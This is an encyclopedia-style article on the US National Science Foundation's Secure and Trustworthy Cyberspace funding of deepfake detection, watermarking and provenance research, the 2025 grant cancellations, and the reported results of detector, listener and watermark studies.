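# NSF Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace funding of deepfake detection and media forensics research

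## The program, the researchers it funded and the cuts of 2025

Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is the main program through which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays university researchers to study computer security and privacy. Since about 2020, some of that money has funded research on images, video and audio made or altered with AI. Researchers in the program have written software to detect these fakes and trace them to the tools that made them, designed marks and records that let viewers check where a file came from, and tested how easily fakes fool people. In April 2025, NSF began cancelling grants on misinformation and several other subjects, and at least one project on detecting fakes lost its grant.

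### Terms used in the research

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI to pass as a real recording, usually of a real person. Synthetic media is a wider term for anything a generative model produced in whole or in part, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A detector is a program that scores how likely a media file is to be fake, using only the file itself. Attribution means identifying which generative model or tool made a fake. A watermark is a hidden signal added to an image or recording when it is made, so that others can check its origin later. Provenance is a verifiable record of a file's origin and edits. *A Survey of Defenses against AI-generated Visual Media* (2024) divides the field into detection, disruption and authentication. Disruption means interfering with the creation of a fake. For example, a person might add small changes ("protective noise")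 to their own photos or recordings so that AI imitates them badly.

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of fake items that it calls fake, and the false positive rate is the share of real items that it calls fake. Whoever runs the detector picks a cut-off score, and lowering it catches more fakes but also flags more real items. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and runs a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector will catch 90 fakes and wrongly flag 495 real videos, so only about 15% of its alarms will be right. Papers often report a single figure instead, the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC covers every cut-off at once, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but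 users can learn little from it about how many false alarms to expect.

### What SaTC pays for

In its last solicitation, or call for proposals, under the program's original name, *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, NSF expected to spend $69 million a year on about 90 awards. Research proposals fell under the CORE designation, which offered Small grants of up to $600,000 over three years and Medium grants of up to $1.2 million over four. EDU grants, for teaching and training, went up to $400,000, or $500,000 if a security specialist worked with an education researcher. Another designation, Transition to Practice, funded work to put existing results into use.

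Some of the program's first deepfake projects began with EAGERs (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research), small grants that NSF can make without the usual outside review. In earlier years the program also funded center-scale projects through Frontier awards, but the last solicitation had no Frontier class.

The IOGAN Act, which became law on December 23, 2020, requires NSF to fund some of this work. Its name refers to generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to detect them. Under section 9202 of title 15, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), NSF's director "shall support" competitively awarded research on manipulated or synthesized content. This research "may include" forensic tools, watermarking, social and behavioral studies, public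 education, and awards coordinated with the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence services. NSF has wide discretion in meeting this duty: the section sets no funding amount, every topic on the list is optional, and NSF could cancel any single grant and still comply. Congress foresaw that other techniques would produce deepfakes, and it wrote the duty to cover synthesized content in general.

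NSF's *Inviting Proposals Related to Information Integrity*, a letter the agency has since archived, went further than the statute. In it, three senior officials asked researchers to send SaTC proposals on misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (true content that someone has manipulated to change its context). CPS-VO's *Information Authenticity*, an archive of posters and slides from the 2022 meeting of SaTC investigators, lists deepfake detection under the keyword "Information Authenticity", together with studies of online disinformation and GPS spoofing. The shared label did no harm in 2022, but by 2025 it linked deepfake detection to disinformation research, which NSF had decided to stop funding.

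### Who received the money

University news offices often announce "an NSF grant" without naming the program, so SaTC awards can be hard to identify. An award title that begins with "SaTC" is nearly conclusive. A listing in the archive of the investigators' meeting is good but weaker evidence, because the archive also includes an undergraduate training site, a kind of project that NSF usually funds through a separate program.

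Siwei Lyu's award at the University at Buffalo has the widest technical range. Lyu (2022) argued in *Combating AI Synthesized Fake Media Beyond Detection* that passive detection cannot protect users well enough or soon enough. The project therefore has four parts, described in the University at Buffalo's *Combating AI Synthesized Media Beyond Detection*. One makes detectors harder to evade by sending each file to a randomly chosen model, so that an attacker cannot know which one to fool. Another attributes fakes to the model that made them. The other two interfere with the data used to train generators, so that either their output carries a trace or training goes badly and the fakes are poor. The University at Buffalo first announced the award at $500,000 and now lists it at $614,723.

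Dan Lin and Liyue Fan set out to build a detector that needs only a few examples of a new kind of fake and keeps learning. Route Fifty's *Real-time deepfake detection that keeps getting better* reported that they received nearly $1.2 million over four years and planned to produce, among other things, a phone app to warn users. Lin later moved to Vanderbilt University, where a newer award has the same title as the first grant, *Self-Learning and Self-Evolving Detection of Altered, Deceptive Images and Videos*. The newer award probably includes money left over from the first, so adding the two could count some money twice.

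In one of the two EAGERs, *SAVED*, Chen (2022) proposed to protect recordings with "environmental fingerprints", traces that a real place leaves in audio and video. In the other, *Safeguarding STEM Education and Scientific Knowledge*, Doss, Mondschein and colleagues ran randomized trials inside surveys to learn how vulnerable American adults, teachers and students are to fake videos. The program also funded work by Kelly Caine, Susan McGregor and Joseph Bonneau on cryptographic provenance, or proof of origin, for publishers. Another project, described in Penn State's *A Curriculum for Watermarking AI-Generated Content*, involves laboratory exercises and an open platform for teaching students, workers and policymakers how watermarks work. The largest single sum, reported in Georgetown University's *Georgetown Secures NSF Grant Focused on Socio-Technical Interventions Against AI-Generated Abuse*,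 is for a project on synthetic imagery of people who did not consent to it. Georgetown gives no date for the award, which matters because a grant made after April 2025 would be direct evidence that NSF still pays for this kind of work.

It is less clear which program funded Matthew Wright's award at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT). NSF credits the award with papers on fooling video detectors and on how journalists use detection tools, but does not name the program in that list. The award's number is close to those of the two EAGERs, which suggests but does not establish that the same program funded it.

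In the table, a dash stands for "not established".

| Award | Program and type | Investigators and institutions | Amount | Dates | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2153112 | SaTC CORE Small | Siwei Lyu (University at Buffalo) | $614,723 | Oct 2022 to Sept 2026 | Harden detectors, attribute fakes, mark or sabotage them at the source |
| 2027398, 2027114 | SaTC | Dan Lin (Missouri), Liyue Fan (UNC Charlotte) | Nearly $1.2 million together | Four years from 2020 | Detector that learns new kinds of fake |
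| 2243161 | SaTC CORE Medium | Dan Lin, lead (Vanderbilt) | – | – | Same project |
| 2039342 | EAGER, shown at SaTC meeting | Yu Chen (Binghamton) | – | – | Authenticate recordings by environmental traces |
| 2039612 | SaTC EAGER | Christopher Doss, Jared Mondschein (RAND); Conrad Tucker (Carnegie Mellon); Lance Bush (Challenger Center) | – | – | Measure who falls for deepfakes in education |
| 1940679 | Shown at SaTC meeting | Kelly Caine (Clemson), Susan McGregor (Columbia), Joseph Bonneau (New York University) | – | – | Cryptographic provenance for digital publishing |
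| – | SaTC EDU | – (Penn State and partners) | – | Aug 2024 to July 2027 | Watermarking curriculum |
| – | SaTC | Elissa Redmiles, Sarah Adel Bargal, Yoshi Kohno (Georgetown); Asia Eaton (Florida International); Amy Adele Hasinoff (Colorado Denver) | $1.2 million, of which $542,000 to Georgetown | – | Counter AI-generated abuse |
| 2040209 | NSF, program unconfirmed | Matthew Wright (RIT) | – | – | Deepfake detection and its use by journalists |
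| 2210011 | NSF EAGER, program unconfirmed | Vandana Janeja, Christine Mallinson (UMBC) | $300,000 | Two years from 2022 | Train listeners to recognize audio deepfakes |
| – | NSF, program unconfirmed | TJ Tsai (Harvey Mudd) | – | Announced June 2020 | Check audio against other recordings of the same event |
| 2146448 | NSF CAREER, program unconfirmed | Shuang Hao (UT Dallas) | – | – | Detect AI-made deceptive content at scale |

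Too many amounts are missing for a total to mean anything.

Several of the unconfirmed NSF awards look like SaTC work, but the evidence does not show that SaTC funded them. UMBC's *Can you catch a deepfake?* describes the Janeja and Mallinson grant as an EAGER, a type NSF uses across the whole agency. The award number comes from *Audio deepfakes*, a survey of the field. UMBC dates the grant to 2022 and reports a later NSF award to build shared infrastructure for the same research. Harvey Mudd College's *NSF Grant Supports Effort to Identify Deep Fake Technology* (2020) names no program for Tsai's project, which checks claims against other primary sources, as historians do. According to *Empowering White box Driven Analytics to Detect AI synthesized Deceptive Content*, Hao holds a CAREER award, NSF's grant for early-career faculty. Design Informatics Lab's *Ren and colleagues received an NSF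 cybersecurity award to counter DeepFake* (2021) reports a 2021 award on tracing the output of generative models. The phrase "cybersecurity award" is consistent with SaTC but does not prove it. Award 1815724 and three awards to Patrick Traynor of the University of Florida (1933208, 2206950 and 2205171) are also unconfirmed as SaTC awards.

Some of the field's money clearly came from outside SaTC. NSF lists award 2429836, worth $225,000 to an institution in the East Lansing area of Michigan, under a program called Emerging Technology Pilots. It pays for a single platform that combines many forensic tools. The description matches Varuna, the platform that RIT researchers are developing, though NSF's entry mentions neither Varuna nor RIT. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a program called Semantic Forensics, and one contractor, Kitware, reports nearly 50 peer-reviewed papers from it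 in *DARPA SemaFor*. The same researchers often draw on several funders, so only the acknowledgment in a given paper shows who paid for it. The University at Buffalo's *Exposing AI-synthesized Media*, for example, lists a DARPA project and a second NSF project for Lyu beside the SaTC award.

### The cancellations of 2025

Pressure on NSF grew from October 2024, when Republican Senator Ted Cruz of Texas published a list of 3,483 "questionable" NSF projects. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against federal censorship of speech. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, arrived at NSF on April 14, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). On April 18, the agency published a new statement of priorities and began canceling grants.

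NSF's official explanation, in *Updates on priorities* (2025), was that it was ending awards that did not fit its priorities, including those on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. It said it would no longer support research against misinformation "that could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. NSF accused nobody of misconduct, and it refused appeals on the ground that the researchers therefore had nothing to dispute.

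The researchers replied that NSF had confused studying how false content spreads with deciding what to remove from a social network, which the companies do by their own rules. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, reported that none of the grant abstracts The New York Times reviewed called for censoring content. Some cuts made little sense even by NSF's own reasoning. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, for example, lost a grant for research on getting around censorship in China.

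Critics also made a legal argument. *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025) quoted Scott Delaney, a Harvard epidemiologist and former attorney, who pointed out that Congress requires NSF to do research on particular topics. The article's example was a law on widening participation in science. The comparable law for media forensics is the IOGAN Act, which is loosely worded and so supports the case against abandoning the field better than the case against ending any one grant.

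Counts of the cancelled grants vary with the date and with what was measured. A spreadsheet of the first round obtained by Nextgov/FCW listed around 430 grants worth $328 million, while DOGE claimed 402 grants and $233 million in savings. Part of the gap may be money that researchers had already spent. Doyle's *National Science Foundation accelerates purge of research grants* (2025) reported another 701 terminations on April 25. Myers reported more than 1,400 grants worth over $1 billion by mid-May, and AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported more than 1,700 later that month, nearly 200 of them at Harvard. NSF released its own list on May 22. Grant Witness, an independent tracker that Delaney runs with Noam Ross and others, found that more than 90 grants on the list had already ended when NSF terminated them.

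On June 23, 2025, in *Thakur v. Trump*, a federal judge in Northern California ordered NSF to restore University of California researchers' grants that it had ended by form letter. NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions by June 30. It restored the unspent money but kept the original end dates, so researchers who needed to make up the lost weeks had to request an extension. The university has only ten campuses, so most of the 45 institutions were presumably partners on joint projects. None of the investigators in the table works at the University of California, so the order probably did not help them.

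### Which deepfake grants NSF cut

Nextgov/FCW reported that the first round of cuts included deepfake detection but did not list the awards. Myers described an RIT grant to design a tool for detecting videos and photos fabricated with AI, but did not give the award number. Wright's award 2040209 is an unlikely match, because it dates from about 2020 and would have had little time left to run. RIT's part of Varuna is a more likely match. If the Michigan award belongs to the same project, work began in October 2024 and most of the budget would still have been unspent.

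NSF lists that Michigan award as active until September 2027. RIT's grant could still have been cancelled, since NSF often gives each university in a joint project its own award and can end one while the other continues. NSF may also have cancelled the RIT grant and later restored it. It is unclear which grant Myers meant and whether it is running now. If Myers meant Varuna, the money probably came from outside SaTC.

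No SaTC award on deepfakes is confirmed to have been terminated. One reason is that the 2020 grants had mostly ended by April 2025. Lyu's award and the Penn State curriculum project were still under way, and the Vanderbilt and Georgetown awards may have been too. The University at Buffalo lists Lyu's award as active, although that label may only reflect the end date on file, which passed on September 30, 2026. The public abstracts of the Buffalo and Penn State projects both mention disinformation. Casey Fiesler, a Colorado researcher who lost a grant on AI literacy, suspected that the word "misinformation" in its abstract was the reason. If the Buffalo and Penn State awards survived, such a word alone was not enough to end a grant. NSF denies keeping a list of words to avoid.

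The lack of a recorded termination is weak evidence that a grant survived. Ross (2026), in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF*, noted in May 2026 that the agency had not updated its public list of terminations since June 2025. In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at UC Berkeley, saying that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding, which the researchers say they never received. The court had restored two of those grants the year before. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records, so Ross's group depends on researchers to report them.

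### The program in late 2026

SaTC still exists, with a new name and less money. NSF replaced the old solicitation with *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, which has an expected $60 million a year for about 75 awards. CORE became RES, with a ceiling of $1.2 million, and NSF dropped Transition to Practice. A new type, SEED, offers up to $300,000 for special topics that NSF announces separately. NSF (2024) posted the opportunity in December 2024, before the change of administration, and last updated it on October 5, 2026. The next proposal target date is January 25, 2027.

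The list of topics does not name deepfakes, but it includes the "provenance and authenticity" of data and attackers' use of AI against people, and a proposal on detection or watermarking could fit under either. NSF also prefers work that holds up against "strong, adaptive attackers" to solutions for a single platform or technology, which counts against a detector that recognizes only current generators. The 2025 policy on misinformation also applies. A detector for voice fraud seems safe under that policy, but one for fake campaign videos might not be, even if both use the same mathematics. NSF's guidance does not specify which detection work the policy rules out.

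Education is the only part of SaTC that NSF has publicly halted. NSF stopped accepting education (EDU) proposals in July 2025 while it revised that part of the program (*SaTC Program Update*, 2025). It has since said the pause continues, and it refers applicants to its scholarship program in AI and cybersecurity and its program for research on computing education. A second watermarking curriculum would have to seek funding from those programs.

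## Laboratory tests of detectors and listeners

Most of these groups' detectors did well on the kind of recording they were designed for, but some did much worse on other kinds. Human listeners judged about three in four clips correctly and tended to make the opposite mistakes from the detectors. The SaTC research here includes only Lin and Fan's detector, the RAND and Carnegie Mellon viewer study and, less certainly, Yu Chen's work on authenticating recordings. The program that made the other NSF awards is unconfirmed, and the University of Florida's vocal tract paper acknowledges only the Office of Naval Research.

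### The shape of the vocal tract

In *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?*, Blue, Warren and colleagues (2022) built a detector that uses the physical limits of the human throat to identify generated speech. A speaker pushes air through a tube and keeps changing its shape with the tongue, jaw and lips. Each shape strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, so the frequencies in a recording carry information about the shape. Ordinary training does not restrict a speech generator to sounds that a throat could make.

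The software first transcribes the recording and cuts it into pairs of neighboring sounds, such as the "ca" and "at" of "cat". It divides each pair into three to seven short, overlapping windows and measures the strength of each frequency in each window. It then searches for a vocal tract that would produce the same pattern. The model tract is a row of 15 tubes of equal length but variable width. At 16,000 audio samples a second, the equations fix the length of each tube at about 1.07 cm, so an average vocal tract of 15.5 cm requires 15 tubes.

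Where two tubes of different width meet, part of the sound wave bounces back. The size of the reflection is r = (A₂ − A₁)/(A₂ + A₁), where A₁ is the cross-sectional area of the tube nearer the vocal cords and A₂ is that of the tube nearer the lips. The program starts with a pipe of constant width, where every r is zero. It adjusts each r up or down and keeps whichever change brings the predicted frequencies closer to the recorded ones. Once they match, it converts the values of r into areas, starting with an assumed average opening of 3.7 square centimeters at the vocal cords and working outward.

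To classify recordings by these areas, Blue and colleagues took real and cloned speech from 51 speakers and looked for sound pairs where the two implied clearly different vocal tract shapes. For many pairs, the cloned speech implied a tract about as wide as a drinking straw. In the word "out", a cut-off of about 2.1 square centimeters at one point in the tract completely separated real from fake speech, but in "like" the two overlapped too much to be useful. The final detector has 865 cut-offs and flags a recording that falls on the fake side of most of those that apply.

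The test used sentences from 249 other speakers in TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech, and copies of their voices made with a free cloning tool. The detector caught 99.5% of the fakes, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Blue and colleagues also reported a precision (the share of alarms that are right) of 99.9%, which does not fit the other figures. With equal numbers of real and fake recordings, a false positive rate of 2.5% allows a precision of at most about 97.6%. For these results, the detector judged all of a speaker's sentences joined together. On single sentences, it caught 92.4% of fakes.

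The 865 cut-offs failed on a different generator, missing nine synthetic clips of Barack Obama and Donald Trump that the company Lyrebird had released as advertising. Blue and colleagues then derived new cut-offs from those clips and a few real speeches. These detected all nine, but a rule will usually fit the examples used to make it. The team concluded that each generator gets the vocal tract wrong in its own way. If so, a defender needs samples from every new tool, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as independent of any generator. Checking every sound pair might remove the need for samples, but it would be slower, and the team left it for later work.

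### Breath and prosody

Traynor's group at Florida then studied features that ordinary listeners notice, such as breathing. People take roughly 8 to 14 breaths a minute when they talk or read aloud. Layton, de Andrade and colleagues (2024), in *Every Breath You Don't Take*, trained a program to find breaths, using about five hours of podcasts in which annotators had marked every breath by hand. A second, much simpler program classifies a recording from the number of breaths per minute, their average length and the average gap between them.

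The team tested the breath detector on 33.6 hours of audio versions of news articles, 27 read by people and 205 by text-to-speech software. It classified all 232 correctly. For comparison, the team tested a large neural network based on wav2vec, a speech model. This network had the best published results on data from ASVspoof 2021, a public competition in detecting fake speech. It labeled 24 of the 27 human readings as fake. After retraining on other news audio, it labeled all 205 synthetic readings as real.

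The detector's perfect score came from a narrow test. The recordings came from four outlets, two with human readers and two with synthetic voices. No outlet supplied both training and test data, so the test compared one outlet's human readers with another outlet's synthetic voices. None of the synthetic audio imitated a particular person in order to deceive. Layton and colleagues expected the detector to do worse once generators produce frequent breaths, and a forger could splice in recorded ones. They also cited earlier evidence that voice conversion, which makes a recording of one real speaker sound like someone else, seems to preserve the original breathing.

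The journal version of *Every Breath You Don't Take*, which acknowledges award 1933208, adds a comparison with a second large detector, Codecfake. The paper's criticism of Codecfake is that it is slow, taking 37 seconds to judge a minute of audio, compared with 0.3 seconds for the breath detector. Apparently at least one large learned detector could handle the news recordings, so wav2vec's failure does not rule out the whole approach.

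The group's 2025 detector uses prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) gave a neural network six measurements: average pitch, variation in pitch, jitter, shimmer, and the average and variation of the balance between clear tone and noise. Jitter and shimmer are small irregularities in timing and loudness, respectively, from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. The design lets researchers see which measurements drove a decision. Jitter, shimmer and average pitch mattered most, and the real voices had less jitter and shimmer than the fakes.

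The detector's accuracy was 93%, but a program that called every clip fake would have scored 96%, because the test set, from ASVspoof 2021, held 589,212 fake clips and 22,617 real ones. A more informative measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. Here it was 24.7%. The competition's four reference detectors scored between 22.4% and 25.6%, so the prosody detector did about as well as the standard methods of 2021. Short clips may have hurt its performance, since a few seconds of speech contain little melody. Warren and colleagues also warned that the detector could mistake people with monotone voices or speech disorders for fakes, a serious drawback for a bank or an emergency line.

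### Mains electricity as a time stamp

Each of the Florida detectors depends on a mistake that a better generator may not make. Yu Chen's group at Binghamton University checks the circumstances of the recording instead. Mains electricity in North America alternates at 60 cycles a second, but the exact frequency drifts as supply and demand change. The drift is nearly the same across a power grid and is effectively random, so a long enough stretch of it identifies when it occurred. Microphones can pick it up as a faint hum, and cameras as flicker in electric light.

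The software checks a file by extracting the frequency of the hum or flicker over time and comparing it with a record of the grid for the claimed time and place of recording. A poor match means that the claim is false or that someone has altered the file. NSF lists several papers on the method under award 2039342. One deals with recordings where the signal is weak. The group tried two ways of estimating the frequency in noise and strengthened the signal with an artificial power source. Another covers files with no time or place attached. The software divides the picture into regions and checks that the flicker agrees across them, which could expose a face pasted into a real scene. In a third, networked security cameras compare signals to find any camera that an attacker controls.

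The abstracts describe the results as feasible and effective but give no error rates, so they don't allow a comparison with Florida's results. The method also has physical limits. A battery-powered phone far from any wiring may record no usable hum. A forger could also play a fake voice through a loudspeaker in an ordinary room and record it again. The new file would carry a genuine hum pattern from the time of re-recording, so the method could expose a false date but could not show that the voice was fake.

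### Learned detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Designers of most detectors train a neural network on many real and fake examples, without a theory of what fakes get wrong. Training picks out whatever separates the two groups, which may be a trace of the generator or an accident of how someone assembled the collection. For example, Layton and colleagues cite earlier research which found that in the ASVspoof data from 2019 and 2021, the length of the silence at the start and end of a clip is a clue to whether the clip is fake, so a detector could score well on that data by measuring the silence.

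A good result on a single dataset is hard to interpret. *SpoTNet* (2023), a detector of synthetic speech developed under award 1815724, had an equal error rate of 0.95% on one ASVspoof dataset. Chen's group trained a detector to distinguish images made by DALL-E 2, an OpenAI generator from 2022, from genuine images in a Stanford collection. Any consistent difference between the two sets, including how the files were compressed, could have helped the detector.

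A second detector from award 1815724 shows how much accuracy can depend on the dataset. *Multimodaltrace* (2023) describes a network that analyzes sound and picture separately and then together, because generators often fail to match the two. It was right 92.9% of the time on FakeAVCeleb, its developers' main benchmark. Accuracy fell to 83.61% on World Leaders and 70% on the Presidential Deepfake dataset, two collections of fake videos of politicians. CPS-VO, which lists projects from several NSF programs, lists the award as Hafiz Malik's project to build a testbed for comparing audio forensics methods.

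Researchers call the ability to avoid such losses generalization. A detector generalizes when it has learned features common to fakes rather than features specific to its training data. The three figures cannot show which specific features caused the losses, because the collections differ in the people filmed, the quality of the video and the tools used to make the fakes. A cut-off that suits one collection may also be too high or too low for another, in which case a new cut-off would recover some of the accuracy without retraining. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so figures for each collection would help to show whether the losses came from the cut-off or from what the detector learned.

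Even a test across datasets is probably easier than real use. Both political collections existed when the developers ran their test, and no test can include fakes from generators that have not been built yet. Lin and Fan's self-updating detector, which Vanderbilt University calls DeepDetect, is meant to address this problem. On a poster for the 2022 investigators' meeting, they added the goal of resisting attacks by other AI systems. These descriptions give goals but no measurements. A convincing test would measure how many examples DeepDetect needs to learn to recognize a new kind of fake, and whether learning the new kind makes it worse at recognizing older ones.

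### Deliberate attacks

The fakes in all of these tests came from people who were not trying to evade the detector. Researchers at RIT, under award 2040209, studied deliberate attempts to evade sequence-based detectors, which look for inconsistencies across many frames of a video and generally catch more fakes than detectors that examine one frame at a time. Others had already fooled single-frame detectors with small, calculated changes to the image, but it was unclear whether this would work on a sequence. According to the abstract that NSF lists, the altered videos fooled sequence-based detectors in up to 99.72% of cases when the attacker knew how the detector worked, and in up to 67.14% when the attacker did not. These are the attackers' best results, and their averages may be lower, but they suggest that keeping a detector secret helps and is not enough protection by itself.

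Faint, calculated noise can also fool audio detectors. Warren and colleagues added such noise to 2,800 clips and cut the accuracy of RawNet2, the best of the four ASVspoof reference detectors, to 0.7%. Their own prosody detector lost little accuracy on the same clips, but they had designed the noise to fool RawNet2. One step in the prosody detector's pitch measurement blocks the usual way of calculating such noise. They concluded from this that the detector is safe from that whole family of attacks. An attacker could still approximate that step or find suitable noise by trial and error, and the paper reports no test of either method.

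Lyu's plan to send each file to a randomly chosen detector is one possible answer. How well it works depends on how different the detectors are. If they all learned the same clues, changes that fool one will often fool the rest.

### How well people do

The largest of these studies, *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker, Crowder and colleagues, 2024), compared the answers of more than 1,200 listeners with those of detectors on the same recordings. The listeners heard 20 clips from each of three widely used datasets and were right 73% of the time, according to the University of Florida's *Listen carefully*.

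People correctly identified real voices significantly more often than the detectors did. When unsure, people tended to answer "real", while the detectors on their default settings leaned toward "fake". Kevin Warren, one of the study's leaders, attributed these tendencies to people mostly hearing real voices and detectors mostly training on fake ones. The ASVspoof 2021 training data, for example, has about nine fake clips for every real one. Some of the difference could easily be reduced by raising a detector's cut-off for answering "fake", which would make its errors more like a person's.

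The listeners' reasons were often already out of date. Some believed that a computer could not produce a convincing British accent, or that laughter in the background proved that a recording was live. One took audible breathing as a sign of a human speaker. Florida's breath detector relies on the same cue, so a generator that produces convincing breathing sounds could fool both. But people also caught fakes that the detectors missed, usually because the voice sounded robotic or the recording was poor.

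The study compared people and machines but did not test them together, so whether they would do better as a pair is an open question. Warren and colleagues concluded in *Pitch Imperfect* that detection needs both. Traynor was more cautious and told the University of Florida that the features each relies on are "not necessarily complementary". The 73% figure describes untrained listeners and the generators in datasets that were already in wide use by 2024, and both voices and expectations have changed since.

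The listening study may well be SaTC research. Its acknowledgments list the Office of Naval Research and NSF awards 1933208, 2206950 and 2205171. The University of Washington's *SOUPS and USENIX Security 2022* (2022) describes a SaTC Frontiers project on protecting marginalized and vulnerable people, led by Kevin Butler of the University of Florida with Traynor among the investigators. Both co-wrote the listening study, and awards 2206950 and 2205171 probably belong to that project, though no document confirms this.

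A smaller study under award 1933208 tested one such vulnerable group, people with cochlear implants. It compared 35 implant users with 87 hearing people, according to NSF's summary. The implant users recognized text-to-speech fakes about as well as the hearing group but did substantially worse with voice conversion, classifying only 67% of the audio correctly. An average over the general public can hide such a difference, which a phone scammer could exploit.

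For video, the main evidence comes from survey trials by Doss and colleagues, under award 2039612 and two companion awards. They asked participants which aspects of a video had helped them judge whether it was authentic, and also about their knowledge of climate change, political views, learning habits and social media use. Every group was vulnerable, and adults were more vulnerable than students, which is a problem for any plan that relies on teachers to protect their classes. People who placed more trust in information were easier to fool. Vulnerability also rose with exposure, which suggests that people may not learn to spot fakes just by seeing more of them. The project's poster gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The most practical finding is that a video's social context (the circumstances around it, not the image quality) helped people identify fakes, although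 respondents used it less than other clues.

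## Watermarks, proof of origin and protective noise

Detectors and human viewers can judge a fake only after someone has made it. Siwei Lyu's SaTC project started from the view that this is too late, and Lyu has since said in the University at Buffalo's *Prof. Siwei Lyu on the Future of Deepfakes*, "Simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate." The alternatives are hidden marks, signed records and noise that spoils imitation. SaTC's confirmed share of this work is small and consists of a detection website from Lyu's group and a project on proof of origin for publishers.

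### Acting before the fake exists

Lyu's project aims to harden detectors, attribute fakes, and plant traces through a generator's training data or sabotage the training. The clearest published result of the award is *DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0* (2024), which acknowledges SaTC-2153112 along with DARPA and two other NSF awards. It describes a free website where anyone can run a file through a choice of open-source detectors. Between February 8 and June 1, 2024, 445 people submitted 4,091 tasks. Processing took about 30 seconds for an image or audio clip and about 90 seconds for a video. The site may be useful, but it detects fakes after they are made, and the project set out to go beyond that.

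Lyu's group has also published on attribution and prevention with money from other funders. *Model Attribution of Face-swap Deepfake Videos* (2022) is about tracing a video to the face-swapping model that made it. It came out months before the SaTC award began and credits a DARPA contract and CITeR, an NSF-backed center for research on identification technology.

In *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound in most speech generators. They ran 13,201 real recordings through six vocoders, so each fake differed from its original only in the vocoder's effects. They then trained a neural network to tell real from fake and identify the vocoder. Its equal error rate was 0.13% on new clips from the same collection and 2.73% after the team resampled some clips and added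 background noise to others.

On another collection, WaveFake, the error rate was 26.95%, slightly worse than the 25.98% of a standard network without the vocoder task. Sun and colleagues blamed vocoders missing from the training data. This explains only part of the loss, because the error rate was 35.53% for one vocoder that was in the training data and 4.60% for one that wasn't. These rates all measure errors in telling real from fake, not in identifying the vocoder. The paper credits CITeR and NSF award 1822190, not the SaTC award.

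A network trained to recognize six vocoders can only attribute a file to one of those six, so practical attribution also needs an "unknown" result. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025) reviews methods that reject a file when it is too unlike every known source, as well as OmniDFA, which learns a new source from a few examples. Attribution of face-swap videos has received less attention, and *FAME* (Ahmad, Peng and Chang, 2025) still called it underexplored.

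Attribution is easier if someone has planted a trace beforehand. Marks in a generator's training images can carry over into the images it produces. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), such marks identified the source of generated images with 100% accuracy, while an ordinary classifier did worse when some images came from generators it had not trained on. That approach needs the developer's cooperation, whereas *FakeTracer* (2023) puts the marks in the faces that a forger would use for training. A face-swapping model trained on them learns to reproduce a "sustainable" trace and remove an "erasable" one, so a face with only the sustainable trace is probably fake. This closely resembles Lyu's plan, but the paper's acknowledgments list only Chinese funders.

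According to the Design Informatics Lab, Ren's 2021 NSF award had the related aim of assessing whether generated content could reliably identify a model's owner, as guidance for future regulation. *Attributing Image Generative Models using Latent Fingerprints* (2023), which Ren co-wrote, describes a way to hide the owner's mark in the internal values from which a generator builds an image. It reports a better balance between accuracy and image quality than earlier methods. However, the method does not guarantee accuracy, and only a limited number of features can serve as fingerprints. It is unclear whether the 2021 award funded this work.

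*Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024), which Lyu co-wrote, presents FacePoison, a method for sabotaging face-swapping tools. These tools begin by finding and cropping the faces in a set of photos, and FacePoison adds faint noise that makes the face-finding software fail. The team trained 315 face-swapping models and scored their output for similarity, where 100% means an identical image. Random noise left the scores at about 90%. With one face finder, FacePoison cut the scores of four of the seven types of model to below 4%, but with another it cut them only to between 57% and 87%.

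Protecting a fifth of the photos left the score at around 90%, so FacePoison gives little protection to anyone who already has many unprotected photos online. It also has no effect on tools that generate or edit faces without first cropping them. Again, the funders were all Chinese.

### How a watermark gets into an image

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from an array of random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues place the mark in that array before the first step. Their software converts the array into frequencies with a Fourier transform, writes a pattern of concentric rings (the key) over the lowest frequencies and converts the array back. The model then generates a picture as usual. The mark slightly affects the layout of the scene but is invisible to a viewer.

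To check a picture, the owner of the model runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise. The software converts the estimate into frequencies and measures its average distance from the key:

d = (1/|M|) Σ |kᵢ − yᵢ|

Here M is the set of positions that the rings cover, k is the key and y is the set of recovered values. If d falls below a threshold, the software reports a watermark. Rings work well because rotating a picture rotates its frequencies by the same angle, which leaves a ring looking the same. Wen and colleagues also calculated how often an unmarked picture would come this close to the key by chance, so the owner can choose a false positive rate directly.

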